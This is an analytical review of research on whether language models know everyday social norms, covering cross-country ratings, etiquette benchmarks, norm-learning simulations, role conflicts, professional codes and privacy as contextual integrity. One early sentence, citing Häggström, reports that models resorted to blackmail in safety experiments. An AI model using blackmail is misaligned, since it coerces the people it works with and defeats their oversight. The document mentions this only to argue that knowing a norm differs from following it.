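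In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, members of the same group (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) have since asked 320 people and six models to estimate the American averages for the same 555 scenarios. The models clearly outperformed the average person. That is a more modest claim than beating 96% of participants, but it does not depend on treating opinions as estimates. People often answered as if each act were simply right or wrong, even though they were asked for an average. This suggests that many people give much the same answer whether they are asked for their own opinion or for the average, which gives some support to the view that ratings are estimates of the norm.

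Häggström also objects that a model can know a norm without following it, and a better comparison would not answer this criticism as easily. Estimating how Americans feel about shouting in church shows only that a model knows the norm. He points out that people break norms they know, and that models that resorted to blackmail in safety experiments very probably knew that blackmail violates social norms.

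### The largest errors

GPT-4.5's worst estimate was for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72 on average and the model rated 3.02. The other three models were all within 1.2 points of the human average. GPT-4.5 may have rated how odd the scene is, since there is little need to wave to a friend who is already in the room. People may have pictured a friend at the door or on a video call.

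Reading caused more general trouble. Three of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 erred most involve it, and together they test one act in several settings, as a grid is meant to. The table gives the human averages and the models' estimates.

| Who rated it | Reading in class | Reading in church | Reading on a downtown sidewalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.89 | 6.43 | 4.45 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.29 | 2.73 | 7.64 |
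| GPT-5 | 7.70 | 8.05 | 6.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.03 | 4.92 | 7.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.15 | 2.35 | 3.25 |

People rated reading on the sidewalk lowest of the three. GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all rated it highest, and Gemini and Claude reversed the human order completely. These are some of the worst cases, picked because GPT-4.5 did badly on them, so they are weak evidence of how often such reversals happen. But they show that a model can match people's ratings closely over the whole grid and still get the effect of setting backwards for a particular act.

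Strimling and colleagues attribute the disagreement about reading in church to the wording. "Reading in church" could mean reading a novel in the pew or reading scripture, hymns and prayers along with everyone else, and they suggest that most models interpreted it the first way and participants the second. Reading in class is also ambiguous, since a pupil may be reading the textbook or a comic under the desk. GPT-5's high ratings for both would fit the more respectable interpretation. Rewording the phrases to state what the person is reading would be an easy test of this explanation, but the study did not do that. If the explanation is right, part of what looks like ignorance of a norm is a different interpretation of an ambiguous phrase.

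GPT-4.5 and Gemini probably misjudged reading on the sidewalk for a different reason. They may have reasoned that people are free to do as they like in a public street, but a pedestrian reading a book gets in the way, and the human average of 4.45 probably reflects that.

For each of two other scenarios, all four models erred in the same direction. They rated kissing at the movies between 6.11 and 7.53, while people gave it 4.57. The researchers suspect that films and novels contain many romantic scenes in cinemas and few annoyed neighbours. The models rated mumbling at the movies between 1.04 and 1.92, while people gave it 4.00. Mumbling generally has a bad reputation, but in a cinema it is the most considerate way to talk. This second error is more relevant to the question of context because the models seem to have applied mumbling's usual reputation where it does not hold.

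The researchers do not comment on another pattern in the list. In seven of the ten scenarios, people's average rating fell between 4.0 and 5.4, near the midpoint of the scale, while GPT-4.5's estimate was much closer to one of the ends. For drinking water at a job interview, for example, people's average was 5.39 and GPT-4.5's estimate was 7.85. An average near the midpoint can mean that most people find the act neither good nor bad, or that half approve and half object. The averages alone can't distinguish these cases, but if opinion was divided, GPT-4.5 may have been predicting the majority's verdict instead of the average.

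Claude Sonnet 4's estimates bunched at 1.25, 2.35, 3.25, 4.25, 6.75, 7.85 and 8.75, leaving a wide gap in the middle of the scale, around 5 and 6. Eight of its ten estimates for the listed scenarios fall exactly on one of those seven values.

### Why averaging several models helps little

The models tended to err in the same direction. The correlation between two models' errors over the 555 scenarios ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance variation in the human ratings explains a little of this. If the 40 people who rated a scenario were unusually lenient, every model would appear to have guessed too low. With a standard error of 0.32, that effect is roughly 0.1, so most of the agreement has another source. Strimling and colleagues interpret it as a common limit of learning about social life from text, but training on much the same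 text would have a similar effect even without such a limit.

Shared errors matter to anyone who hopes to get a better answer by asking several models. If $n$ estimators are equally accurate, with error variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have errors that correlate at $\rho$, the variance of the error in their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

The six correlations among the four models average about 0.49. Averaging all four would leave about 62% of a single model's error variance, and adding more similarly correlated models could not bring it below about 49%. If the errors were uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), averaging 20 estimators would leave only 5%.

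Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues found that individual people made far worse estimates than the models, but people's errors were idiosyncratic, so averaging their estimates improved them greatly. Averaging the models' estimates changed little. Because people and models err on different scenarios, combining their estimates substantially outperformed using either alone. To predict whether customers will mind a robot humming in an elevator, a company would do better to combine one model's estimate with those of a few dozen people than to average the estimates of six models.

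### What a high overall fit can hide

An $R^2$ of 0.89 sounds like knowledge of which acts suit which settings, but part of it could come from something simpler. Fighting is unacceptable nearly everywhere, and almost anything is riskier at a job interview than in a park. A model that knew only such general facts, and nothing about particular combinations, would already get many scenarios roughly right. To see how many, one can split each rating into parts:

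$$r_{as} = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_s + \gamma_{as}.$$

Here $r_{as}$ is the average rating of act $a$ in setting $s$, and $\mu$ is the average over the whole grid. The act effect, $\alpha_a$, is the act's average over all settings minus $\mu$. The setting effect, $\beta_s$, is the setting's average over all acts minus $\mu$. The remainder, $\gamma_{as}$, is specific to that act in that setting.

Suppose people rate laughing 8 at a party and 1 at a funeral, and whispering 5 at both. The overall average is 4.75. Laughing averages 4.5 and whispering 5, so the act moves a rating only 0.25 from the overall average. The party averages 6.5 and the funeral 3, so the setting moves it 1.75. Adding these effects to the overall average gives the following predictions.

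| Scenario | Rating | Predicted from act and setting alone | Special to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing at a party | 8 | 6.25 | +1.75 |
| Laughing at a funeral | 1 | 2.75 | −1.75 |
| Whispering at a party | 5 | 6.75 | −1.75 |
| Whispering at a funeral | 5 | 3.25 | +1.75 |

The predictions wrongly make whispering at a party more fitting than laughing there. The squared distances of the ratings from their mean of 4.75 add up to a total variation of 24.75. The act accounts for 0.25 of this, the setting for 12.25 and the particular pairing of the two for the remaining 12.25. Knowing how fitting each act and each setting is on average would therefore explain 12.5 of the 24.75, or about half, but would miss that laughter suits a party and not a funeral.

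The share of variation that general effects explain depends heavily on which acts are in the grid. Adding fighting, rated 0 in both settings, to laughing and whispering raises that share from 51% to 70%, although the ratings for laughing and whispering stay the same. The grid of 555 scenarios contains several acts of this kind, such as fighting, spitting and farting, which probably raise the share that a model can explain without any sense of context.

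The high fit does, however, set a minimum on how much of the pair effects GPT-4.5 explained. Over a complete grid, the general effects and the pair effects are uncorrelated, so the variation that a model fails to explain is the sum of what it misses in each. GPT-4.5 left 11% unexplained, and at worst all of that lies in the pair effects. If these make up a share $i$ of the variation in people's ratings, GPT-4.5 must have explained at least $1 - 0.11/i$ of them. The table gives this minimum for three possible values of $i$.

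| Model | $i$ = 15% | $i$ = 25% | $i$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 ($R^2$ = 0.91) | at least 40% | at least 64% | at least 82% |
| GPT-4.5 ($R^2$ = 0.89) | at least 27% | at least 56% | at least 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 ($R^2$ = 0.82) | no guarantee | at least 28% | at least 64% |

If half the variation comes from the pairing of act and setting, as in the invented example, all three models must know a great deal about which acts suit which settings. If only 15% does, Claude Sonnet 4 could have reached its score without any such knowledge. Price and Bouffard found that these pairings accounted for a substantial share of the variation among their undergraduates, which counts against the lowest values, but their study used different acts, and fewer of them.

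Nobody seems to have published this split for a language model. Strimling and colleagues report only the overall fit and the largest errors. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) came close for human ratings by separating each act's average over settings from its deviation in each setting. In the invented example, laughing would have an average of 4.5 and deviations of +3.5 and −3.5. These deviations still mix the funeral's effect on all acts with its effect on laughing in particular, so they don't isolate the effect of the pairing. The group's later comparison of models with people in 90 societies, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), examines differences between societies and does not make the split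 either.

So it is unclear how much of the models' success on the American grid reflects knowledge of context. Some of the errors look as if the models were relying on general effects. GPT-4.5 rated reading too low in class and church, where rules are strict, and too high on the sidewalk, where they are loose. All four models gave mumbling its usual bad rating in the one place where it is polite. Kissing at the movies fits this account less well, and ten scenarios chosen for their large errors can't settle the question.

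The test would need no new ratings, because Strimling and colleagues have made their data available. One would calculate $\gamma_{as}$ for all 555 scenarios, once from people's averages and once from a model's estimates, and correlate the two sets. Chance variation among 40 raters also affects the pair effects, so one should divide the participants at random into halves and measure how well the pair effects from one half predict those from the other, which gives a standard for the model to meet. If a model's estimates reflected only general facts about each setting and each act, such as that funerals are solemn and belching is rude, it would score zero on this test, whatever its $R^2$.

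## Rules that differ between countries and communities

The American grid covers different settings in a single country. Researchers need ratings of the same scenarios from many countries to test whether models also know how a rule changes from one country to another. Eriksson and colleagues collected such ratings between July 2023 and May 2024 for the Global Study of Everyday Norms, published in 2025. In the study, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations, 150 scenarios in all, on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The behaviours include kissing, eating, crying and using a mobile phone, and the situations include a funeral, a library, a bus and a party.

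The societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity tended to be more permissive overall, especially about behaviour that people find vulgar. But they were less permissive about behaviour that is inconsiderate in a particular situation. A model that only ranked countries from strict to lenient would therefore misjudge many scenarios.

### The size of the differences and their pattern

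In September 2026 Eriksson and colleagues compared these ratings with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked the models for average ratings in the same way as for the American grid, but named each of the 90 societies in turn.

They then measured two things for each scenario. The *size* measure is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of people's average ratings. A value of 1 means that the model's estimates vary across societies as much as people's average ratings do. The *pattern* measure is the correlation across societies between the model's estimates and people's averages, which is high if the model's estimates are higher for societies that find the act more acceptable. A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other, as in this invented example.

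| Society | People's average | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Size (1 is correct) | | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Pattern (1 is perfect) | | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Model 1 ranks the societies correctly but greatly understates the differences between them. Model 2's estimates vary across societies exactly as much as people's judgments do, but they are unrelated to each society's actual position.

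The real models did poorly on both measures. The last column of the next table gives a different correlation, calculated across the 150 scenarios within each society and then averaged over societies.

| Model | Size | Pattern | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

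Within a society, the models' ratings matched people's fairly well on which scenarios are acceptable. They varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely across scenarios as people's ratings did, so the small differences between societies do not come from a general failure to use the whole scale. Chance variation in the survey also explains little, since correcting for it raises the measure of size only to between 0.47 and 0.54 and the measure of pattern only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

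The two measures together show how much a model gains from knowing the country. Suppose its estimates for a scenario have $c$ times the spread of people's averages and correlate with them at $r$. Leaving aside errors in the overall level, its squared error, divided by the squared error of giving every society the same rating, is

$$1 + c^2 - 2cr.$$

With the averages in the table, this comes to 0.98 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three of the four models would therefore have done about as well on a typical scenario by ignoring the country. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over very different scenarios, and the models did better on scenarios where societies differ most.

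The formula also shows that underestimating the differences between countries can make estimates more accurate. The error is smallest when $c$ equals $r$, so a forecaster who barely knows which societies are stricter should keep the estimates close together. At a correlation of 0.27, the best spread is 27% of the real one, and GPT-5's was 49%. The main problem in estimating a single country's value is therefore the weak correlation, and spreading the estimates further apart would make them worse. The narrow spread would still mislead someone who wants to know how much countries differ, because the models make countries look more alike than they are.

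### Kissing and talking

The models matched the pattern much better for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The four models did well and poorly on largely the same behaviours.

The survey results suggest a possible reason. Some participants also said whether a person who disapproves of the behaviour would mainly consider it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Models did better on behaviours that people more often called vulgar, even after the researchers controlled for how much societies differed. The researchers found this first in GPT-5, publicly registered the prediction and then confirmed it in the other three models. Inconsiderateness and lack of sense did not have the same effect.

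Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about differences in sexual propriety than about differences in small talk, so models have more text to learn from. This is plausible, since a travel guide will warn visitors about kissing in public but is less likely to mention how people feel about talking on a bus. But with only 15 behaviours, and with kissing, flirting and cursing far more vulgar than the rest, the evidence doesn't separate the effect of vulgarity from the effects of other things these three have in common.

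Accuracy also varied by country. After removing each society's overall tendency to rate high or low, the researchers found smaller errors in more developed societies, with correlations between error and the Human Development Index of −0.52 to −0.77. Most of this relationship disappeared once they accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied across scenarios, so the correlations don't establish that models know rich countries better because more text comes from them. Development and the variation in ratings are so closely related that a sample of 85 societies is too small to tell which of them matters.

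GPT-5 came closer to the average than nearly every participant on the American grid. Across the 90 societies, it came closer than 55% of respondents on average, but in one society it came closer than only 5%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 82%. The two studies used different scenarios and scales, so the drop can't be attributed to geography alone.

The human ratings are also imperfect because the samples were not representative. In the average society, about 70% of respondents were students. To check whether this explained the poor results, the researchers asked GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students instead. The correlation with the students' actual ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. The researchers also compared the survey's measures of religious belief, gender attitudes and personal freedom with those from nationally representative surveys, and found correlations of 0.73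 to 0.85 across societies. The samples therefore seem good enough to show that the models' pattern is weak, though not to determine the exact figure.

### Changing the language or leaving out the country

To test whether models know more about a society when asked in its language, the researchers repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in a language of each society's survey. The pattern correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the differences between societies in the models' answers grew but stayed smaller than the real ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the measure of the size of these differences rose from 0.41 to 0.82, close to the correct value, but the pattern correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so most of the added variation apparently did not match the real differences between societies.

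A further test strengthens this suspicion. If a model answers differently in German and in Chinese whatever country it is asked about, asking about each country in its own language will create differences unrelated to norms. The researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four languages. Using each country's own language brought the estimated differences closer to the real ones in two models, by roughly one standard error each, and did not help the other two. Algeria and Saudi Arabia gave a cleaner comparison because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the difference between these two countries in either English or Arabic.

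Many users never mention a country, so the researchers also asked the models for ratings without naming one. For three of the models, these ratings were closest to the same model's estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. But when the researchers ranked 90 societies by how close people's actual ratings were to each model's ratings without a named country, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

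### Etiquette in 75 countries

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models apply rules of etiquette to stories. It contains 2,633 short situations based on etiquette in 75 countries, as described in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource. In one, Michael finishes every bite at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The story doesn't say where this happens. According to the Atlas, guests in Egypt should leave a little food on the plate as a sign of abundance and appreciation, so the correct answer for Egypt is that Michael's behaviour is not acceptable.

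The researchers asked models to answer yes, no or neutral, and gave them different amounts of help. The easiest version included the rule itself. A harder one gave only the country and a general value, such as appreciation for the host's effort. The hardest gave only the country.

| Information given | People | Best models |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | 95.6% | 87.6% (GPT-4), 81.8% (Mistral-7B) |
| Country and general value | 91.6% | 59–63% |
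| Country only | not tested | 51–56% |

These models are out of date, and few people took part. Two graduate students made the judgments for the first row, and three from each of India, China and South Korea judged 12 situations per country for the second. GPT-4 also had an advantage because OpenAI's models had written and filtered the situations. The drop of more than 20 points when the rule is removed is still informative because it separates knowing a country's rule from applying a stated rule.

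Models did worst on the neutral cases, averaging 42% accuracy even when they were given the rule, against 98% for people. Rao and colleagues see overconfidence and a tendency to agree, but the labels may also be part of the cause. In a neutral example for Mexico, the rule is that people may compliment the food whether or not they like it, and in the story Alex shares lunch with a friend who arrives unexpectedly. The label is "neutral" because the rule is irrelevant to the story, but the question asks whether Alex did something acceptable, and "yes" is a true answer.

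Judging labelled stories also differs from what chatbots usually do. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) turned the same etiquette norms into open requests for advice, opinions, explanations and written text, and had a language model check the replies for violations. They distinguished norms between people, which a chatbot breaks by giving bad advice, from norms such as politeness that apply to the chatbot's own conversation. For norms between people, naming the country in the request clearly helped only Gemini 2 Flash, whose violation rate fell from 22% to 16%. GPT-4o's rate stayed at 15%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 4% to 7%. All three violated norms less often for Western countries such as Sweden than for China or South Korea. Cheng and colleagues present the figures as a demonstration, and no human experts had checked the judging model's verdicts.

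### Models as judges for people in different countries

Studies often rely on a judging model because human judges are slow and expensive. This assumes that one judge's standard suits everybody. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) tested this assumption with 60 annotators, five from each of 12 countries. They read short scenes in which an AI system might be doing something wrong, such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion, and said whether it was, partly was or wasn't. In one scene, set in the Philippines, a user attributes symptoms to *usog*, a folk belief that a stranger's greeting or gaze can cause illness. The AI rejects the explanation but agrees to keep a log of the visit for a doctor. It is debatable whether keeping the log endorses the belief.

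The scenes addressed 11 such questions. The majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one, and on four, some countries' majorities said yes while others' said no. Annotators in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than the rest about stereotypes. But each country had only five annotators, so one person can change a majority, and some of these splits would appear by chance. The scenes also varied by country because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them to suit each culture, so a difference between countries may come from the scenes as well as the annotators.

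Four models then judged the same scenes. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human majority in 67.7% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher than Gemini on a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The models agreed most with people in countries where people agreed most with one another, such as Nigeria. Some of the lower agreement in other countries therefore comes from disagreement among the people there, rather than from the models' ignorance of the culture.

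Ayad and colleagues then tested 13 models in conversations set in each country. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 for political bias when no culture was specified and 2.7 on average when one was. They conclude that tests without a cultural setting give a false picture. That conclusion is sound, but the scores don't show that the model treats Egyptians more neutrally than Americans, because the subject changed together with the country. The conversations with no specified culture were about American conservatives and progressives, while others concerned religion or colonial history.

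### Rules that no model has read about

Even a complete record of national norms would go out of date. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings for around 2003 as well as the present, then compared the estimated changes with those measured using an earlier survey of 26 of the same societies. When they excluded listening to headphones, whose growing acceptance is well documented, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated changes correlated with the measured ones (0.35). The correlation was about zero for the other three models.

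Many rules are also never written down. A new employee at a care home has to find out who may change the television channel and how residents queue for snacks. *NormGym* tests whether a model can learn such rules, using 50 invented norms. The model controls a newcomer with errands to run in a small grid world, such as a cafe with 6 to 10 people in it. Forbidden moves are possible, but a red X appears for one step over anyone who makes one. After 200 steps, the researchers freeze the model's belief about the rule and test the model with new starting positions and goals, in the same layout and in an unfamiliar one. The model succeeds if it completes its errands without breaking the rule.

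| Newcomer | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could follow the rules when it knew them, so most of its failures came from not discovering them. The human figure of 88% is based on the best of about four people for each of 25 norms. It shows that people can discover the rules, but it overstates how often an ordinary person would.

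The models' stated beliefs improved most after they were penalised, less after they saw someone else penalised and hardly at all after they saw people act without a penalty. Yet a single unpunished move can refute a wrong theory. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, came to believe that nobody may move within six squares of a member of another group. Over the next 56 steps, other people made 173 such moves without penalty, but it gave up the belief only when it was penalised itself.

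The set-up favours learning from violations to some extent, because the model kept a permanent record of them but saw only the last ten steps of everything else. That is a weak explanation here, since there were about three contradicting moves per step, so about thirty were usually in view. People who did the task mostly said that they had relied on watching others, or on watching others and their own mistakes equally. A care robot that learned as these models did would have to offend residents to learn their rules.

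Training helped only a little. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some of the norms and tested it on different norms of the same type. Its success rate rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

### Habits mistaken for rules

Someone who learns a community's rules by watching its members may mistake their personal habits for shared rules. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), the community is a group of models that debate exam questions. Each group has an arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". The members share their reasoning with a newcomer who follows the rule and answer "No response." to one who doesn't. This sanction is less informative than a red X and closer to how people exclude someone without explaining why.

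A newcomer that could only look back over its last ten debates rarely learned the rule, even when the model was a version of Claude Sonnet. Newcomers did much better when Wynn and colleagues added a separate step in which a model studied the community's messages and edited the newcomer's reply to fit. They conclude that models need a dedicated component for inferring norms, but part of the gain may come simply from the added step's instruction to look for a norm.

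The researchers then gave individual members harmless habits that nobody enforced. Newcomers copied these habits along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied them most. One model's written summary of the rule listed the required symbol and three irrelevant markers as if all four were compulsory. Some versions of the editing step saw only examples of acceptable messages, which helps explain the mistake. Versions that also compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied the habits less, but did not stop copying them.

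This seems to contradict a result from *NormGym*, in which the researchers added an unpunished habit to everyone's behaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the rule. But they tested only the eight norms that the model had already mastered. Their red X also marked the exact move that broke the rule, whereas "No response." doesn't show which part of a message was at fault. How well models separate rules from habits probably depends on how clearly the community signals its disapproval, and real communities often give little more than silence.

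Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which children did so less when copying had a downside. To see whether models would do the same, the researchers capped replies at 200 words and gave members habits that used many words, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply in nearly all versions, and Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the editing role, lost more than half of each. The researchers attribute this to continued copying, because the models that had copied most before also lost most, and a newcomer that uses its words on a sonnet has few left for the answer or the rule.

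## What a role permits, and who may tell what to whom

Within a single community, the rules also depend on a person's role. A lifeguard on duty may order swimmers out of the water, and she has to keep watching them. If she visits the same beach on her day off, nobody has to obey her and she can read a novel. The permission and the duty both come with the role, and she needs the permission to do the duty, because she could hardly keep swimmers safe if they were free to ignore her. A collection such as NormBank can list what each role permits, but a list doesn't settle what to do when a person's two roles require different things at once.

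### Two roles at once

A researcher facing a crucial deadline learns that her child has a high fever and needs to go to the emergency room. As a researcher she should finish the paper, and as a parent she should leave. This is a *role conflict*, in which one person can't meet the expectations of two roles at once. Institutions prevent some conflicts in advance, for instance by having a judge step aside when a relative appears in court. Otherwise the person has to weigh the particulars. *RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song et al., 2025) opens with the researcher's dilemma and notes that the usual answer could change if the paper matters greatly to her career and her partner can easily look after the child.

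To see whether language models weigh details such as urgency, researchers gave ten models 13,914 short stories whose narrator is torn between two roles, such as grandfather and police officer. GPT-4.1 wrote expectations for 65 roles and turned each one into a routine, an important and a critical situation. For example, a grandparent who is expected to keep in touch with the family may have a holiday coming up or a relative in crisis. Each of the 1,546 pairs of roles appears in all nine combinations of urgency, and the tested models have to say which role the narrator should put first.

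Shin and colleagues use the more urgent situation as the standard. To check their labels, they had three people compare the situations in 300 stories, and the majority agreed with the intended order in 98% of cases. But the three people judged only which situation was more urgent, not which role the narrator should choose, so the study has no human answers to its main question. The two judgments can differ. In the researcher's case, a partner at home can do what a parent should do, even though the fever is just as urgent.

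The scoring causes a further problem. For each pair of roles, let $p_{\text{more}}$ be the share of stories in which the model picks the first role when that role's situation is the more urgent, and define $p_{\text{equal}}$ and $p_{\text{less}}$ in the same way. The score is the average over all pairs of

$$100\left[(p_{\text{more}}-1)^2 + (p_{\text{equal}}-0.5)^2 + p_{\text{less}}^2\right].$$

A model that always chooses according to urgency and shows no favouritism scores 0. The ten models scored between 72 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 86 (an early version of OLMo 2). Shin and colleagues put the score for random choice at 50 and conclude that the models did worse than chance.

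That conclusion doesn't follow. With one answer per story, each $p$ rests on only three answers, so coin tosses will often favour one role by chance. This adds 0.25/3 to each of the three terms on average and raises the expected score for coin tossing from 50 to 75. Consistently favouring one role also raises the score, even for a model that responds strongly to urgency.

| How the choice is made | Score | More urgent role chosen, when urgency differs |
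|---|---|---|
| By urgency, with ties going to a favourite | 25 | 100% |
| By urgency for half the pairs, by favourite for the rest | 75 | 75% |
| By one coin toss per story | 75 | 50% |
| Always by favourite | 125 | 50% |

A score near 75 can therefore come from a model that ignores urgency or from one that usually follows it.

GPT-4.1 chose a role slightly more often when its situation was more urgent, but it kept choosing the same favourite roles even when their situations were less urgent. It chose air traffic controllers, ambulance drivers, nursing assistants and lifeguards most often. These preferences may be partly reasonable, since a controller who walks away from a routine task can still endanger lives.

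Other preferences are harder to defend. Among family roles, GPT-4.1 favoured female ones less than male or gender-neutral ones, although the expectations and situations were identical. Family roles received 16.3% of its preferences overall, rising to 26.7% when the question began "As a man" but only to 18.6% when it began "As a woman". These comparisons don't assume that urgency should decide, but they come from forced choices, which rule out common solutions such as asking for an extension or calling a neighbour, as Shin and colleagues acknowledge.

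### One value in four professions

A model's answer is easier to judge as right or wrong when the role has written rules, as many professional roles do. In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) used 24 professional codes and official documents, mostly British, American and international, to work out what honesty, autonomy and confidentiality require in medicine, law, finance and national security. They found that the same word meant different things in different fields.

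| Profession | To whom honesty is chiefly owed | What confidentiality protects | When disclosure is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The patient | The patient's information, even after death | To prevent serious, foreseeable harm, among other grounds |
| Law | The court, and then the client | The client's information, without time limit | To prevent a death, or a fraud that uses the lawyer's services |
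| Finance | Markets and business partners in general | The employer's information as well as the client's | To report suspicious transactions, or serious breaches after internal steps fail |
| National security | Ministers and oversight bodies | Sources, methods and classified material | To expose criminal conduct, through internal channels first |

In medicine, autonomy mainly means the patient's right to decide, including to refuse treatment for any reason, while in finance it mainly means the professional's independence from clients and employers.

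Exceptions also differ by role. A doctor may withhold the truth from a patient if hearing it would cause serious harm, but only temporarily and after consulting colleagues. A lawyer has no such exception, but need not volunteer an uncomfortable truth that the client hasn't asked about.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote 107 scenarios from these rules and collected ten answers to each from 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Three of the tested models also judged whether each recommended action matched the professional rule and what kind of reason the answer gave.

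The models recommended appropriate actions 95.9% of the time, meaning actions in line with the chosen documents. But only 46.1% of the answers justified the action with the relevant profession's rules. Another 42.1% appealed to a general principle, such as the importance of honesty, without tying it to the profession. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cited the right rules most often, in 76.9% of its answers, and Gemma 2 27B least often, in 25.6%.

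This gap matters because a model can often choose the right action from a general principle alone. In one scenario, a patient asks a doctor whether an operation will affect a physically demanding job. In the legal counterpart, a client asks a solicitor about the chances of winning at trial. Both should get a candid answer, so a model that applied only the principle of answering questions honestly would pass both. A pair in which neither the patient nor the client asks is a sharper test, because the doctor's and solicitor's duties differ in that case. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi caution that a score near the maximum doesn't by itself show that models adapt to the profession.

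In a second experiment, they changed details that should *not* affect the answer.

| Detail changed | Appropriate answers |
|---|---|
| Profession named, or left for the model to infer | 89.1%, 88.1% |
| Model makes the decision, or advises | 89.0%, 88.1% |
| High stakes, or low stakes | 93.7%, 83.4% |

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi take the tiny effect of naming the profession as a sign that models can recognise it from the facts. But we would also expect a tiny effect if a model applied the same general principle in every case and didn't need to recognise the profession.

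Changing the stakes had a larger effect, and its direction depended on the rule. Overall, models did better when the stakes were high. On medical honesty, several models reliably told patients about serious matters but not minor ones, although doctors owe patients candour about both. Llama 3.1 70B gave appropriate answers 100% of the time at high stakes and 8.8% at low stakes. On medical confidentiality, 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, with Gemma 3 27B falling from 92.5% to 30.0%. Models may be more willing to disclose information when a matter looks more serious, which would improve their answers on honesty and worsen them on confidentiality.

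Doctors may break confidence to prevent serious harm, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote the high-stakes cases to fall just short of that threshold. How bad the confidentiality result is depends on where the threshold lies, and no doctor or other professional checked their reading of the rules. Some of the models' disclosures may therefore come from placing the threshold lower rather than from failing to apply the duty, though Gemma's fall seems too steep for that to be the whole explanation.

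### The five parts of an information flow

The table of professions describes confidentiality from the side of the professional who holds the information, but a fuller account has to include the person who receives it. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the context it comes from. On this view, privacy isn't the same as secrecy, and patients who tell doctors things they tell nobody else keep their privacy as long as the information goes only where medical norms allow. Under one such norm, which Zimmer (2005) describes in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, a patient may appropriately discuss a physical condition with medical staff, but not a salary. Zimmer also stresses that being in a public place doesn't remove all limits on what others may do with information about a person.

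Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, list five parameters that every privacy norm has to specify:

- the *subject*, whom the information is about
- the *sender*, who passes it on
- the *recipient*, who gets it
- the *type of information*
- the *transmission principle*, the condition under which it passes, such as "with consent", "with notice" or "in return for the same"

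They insist that a norm describe the people involved by role. "Dr Lee told Sam" leaves the information flow ambiguous, because Sam may be a colleague at the hospital, a neighbour or both.

Changing one parameter can matter a lot. Suppose a doctor tells someone that her patient Jordan has epilepsy, without first asking Jordan. We can vary who she tells while keeping the subject, sender, type of information and transmission principle the same.

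| Recipient | Is it fitting? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The neurologist to whom she has referred Jordan | Yes | The neurologist needs the diagnosis to treat Jordan and has the same duty of confidentiality |
| Jordan's brother | Usually not | He may care about Jordan, but he has no part in the treatment |
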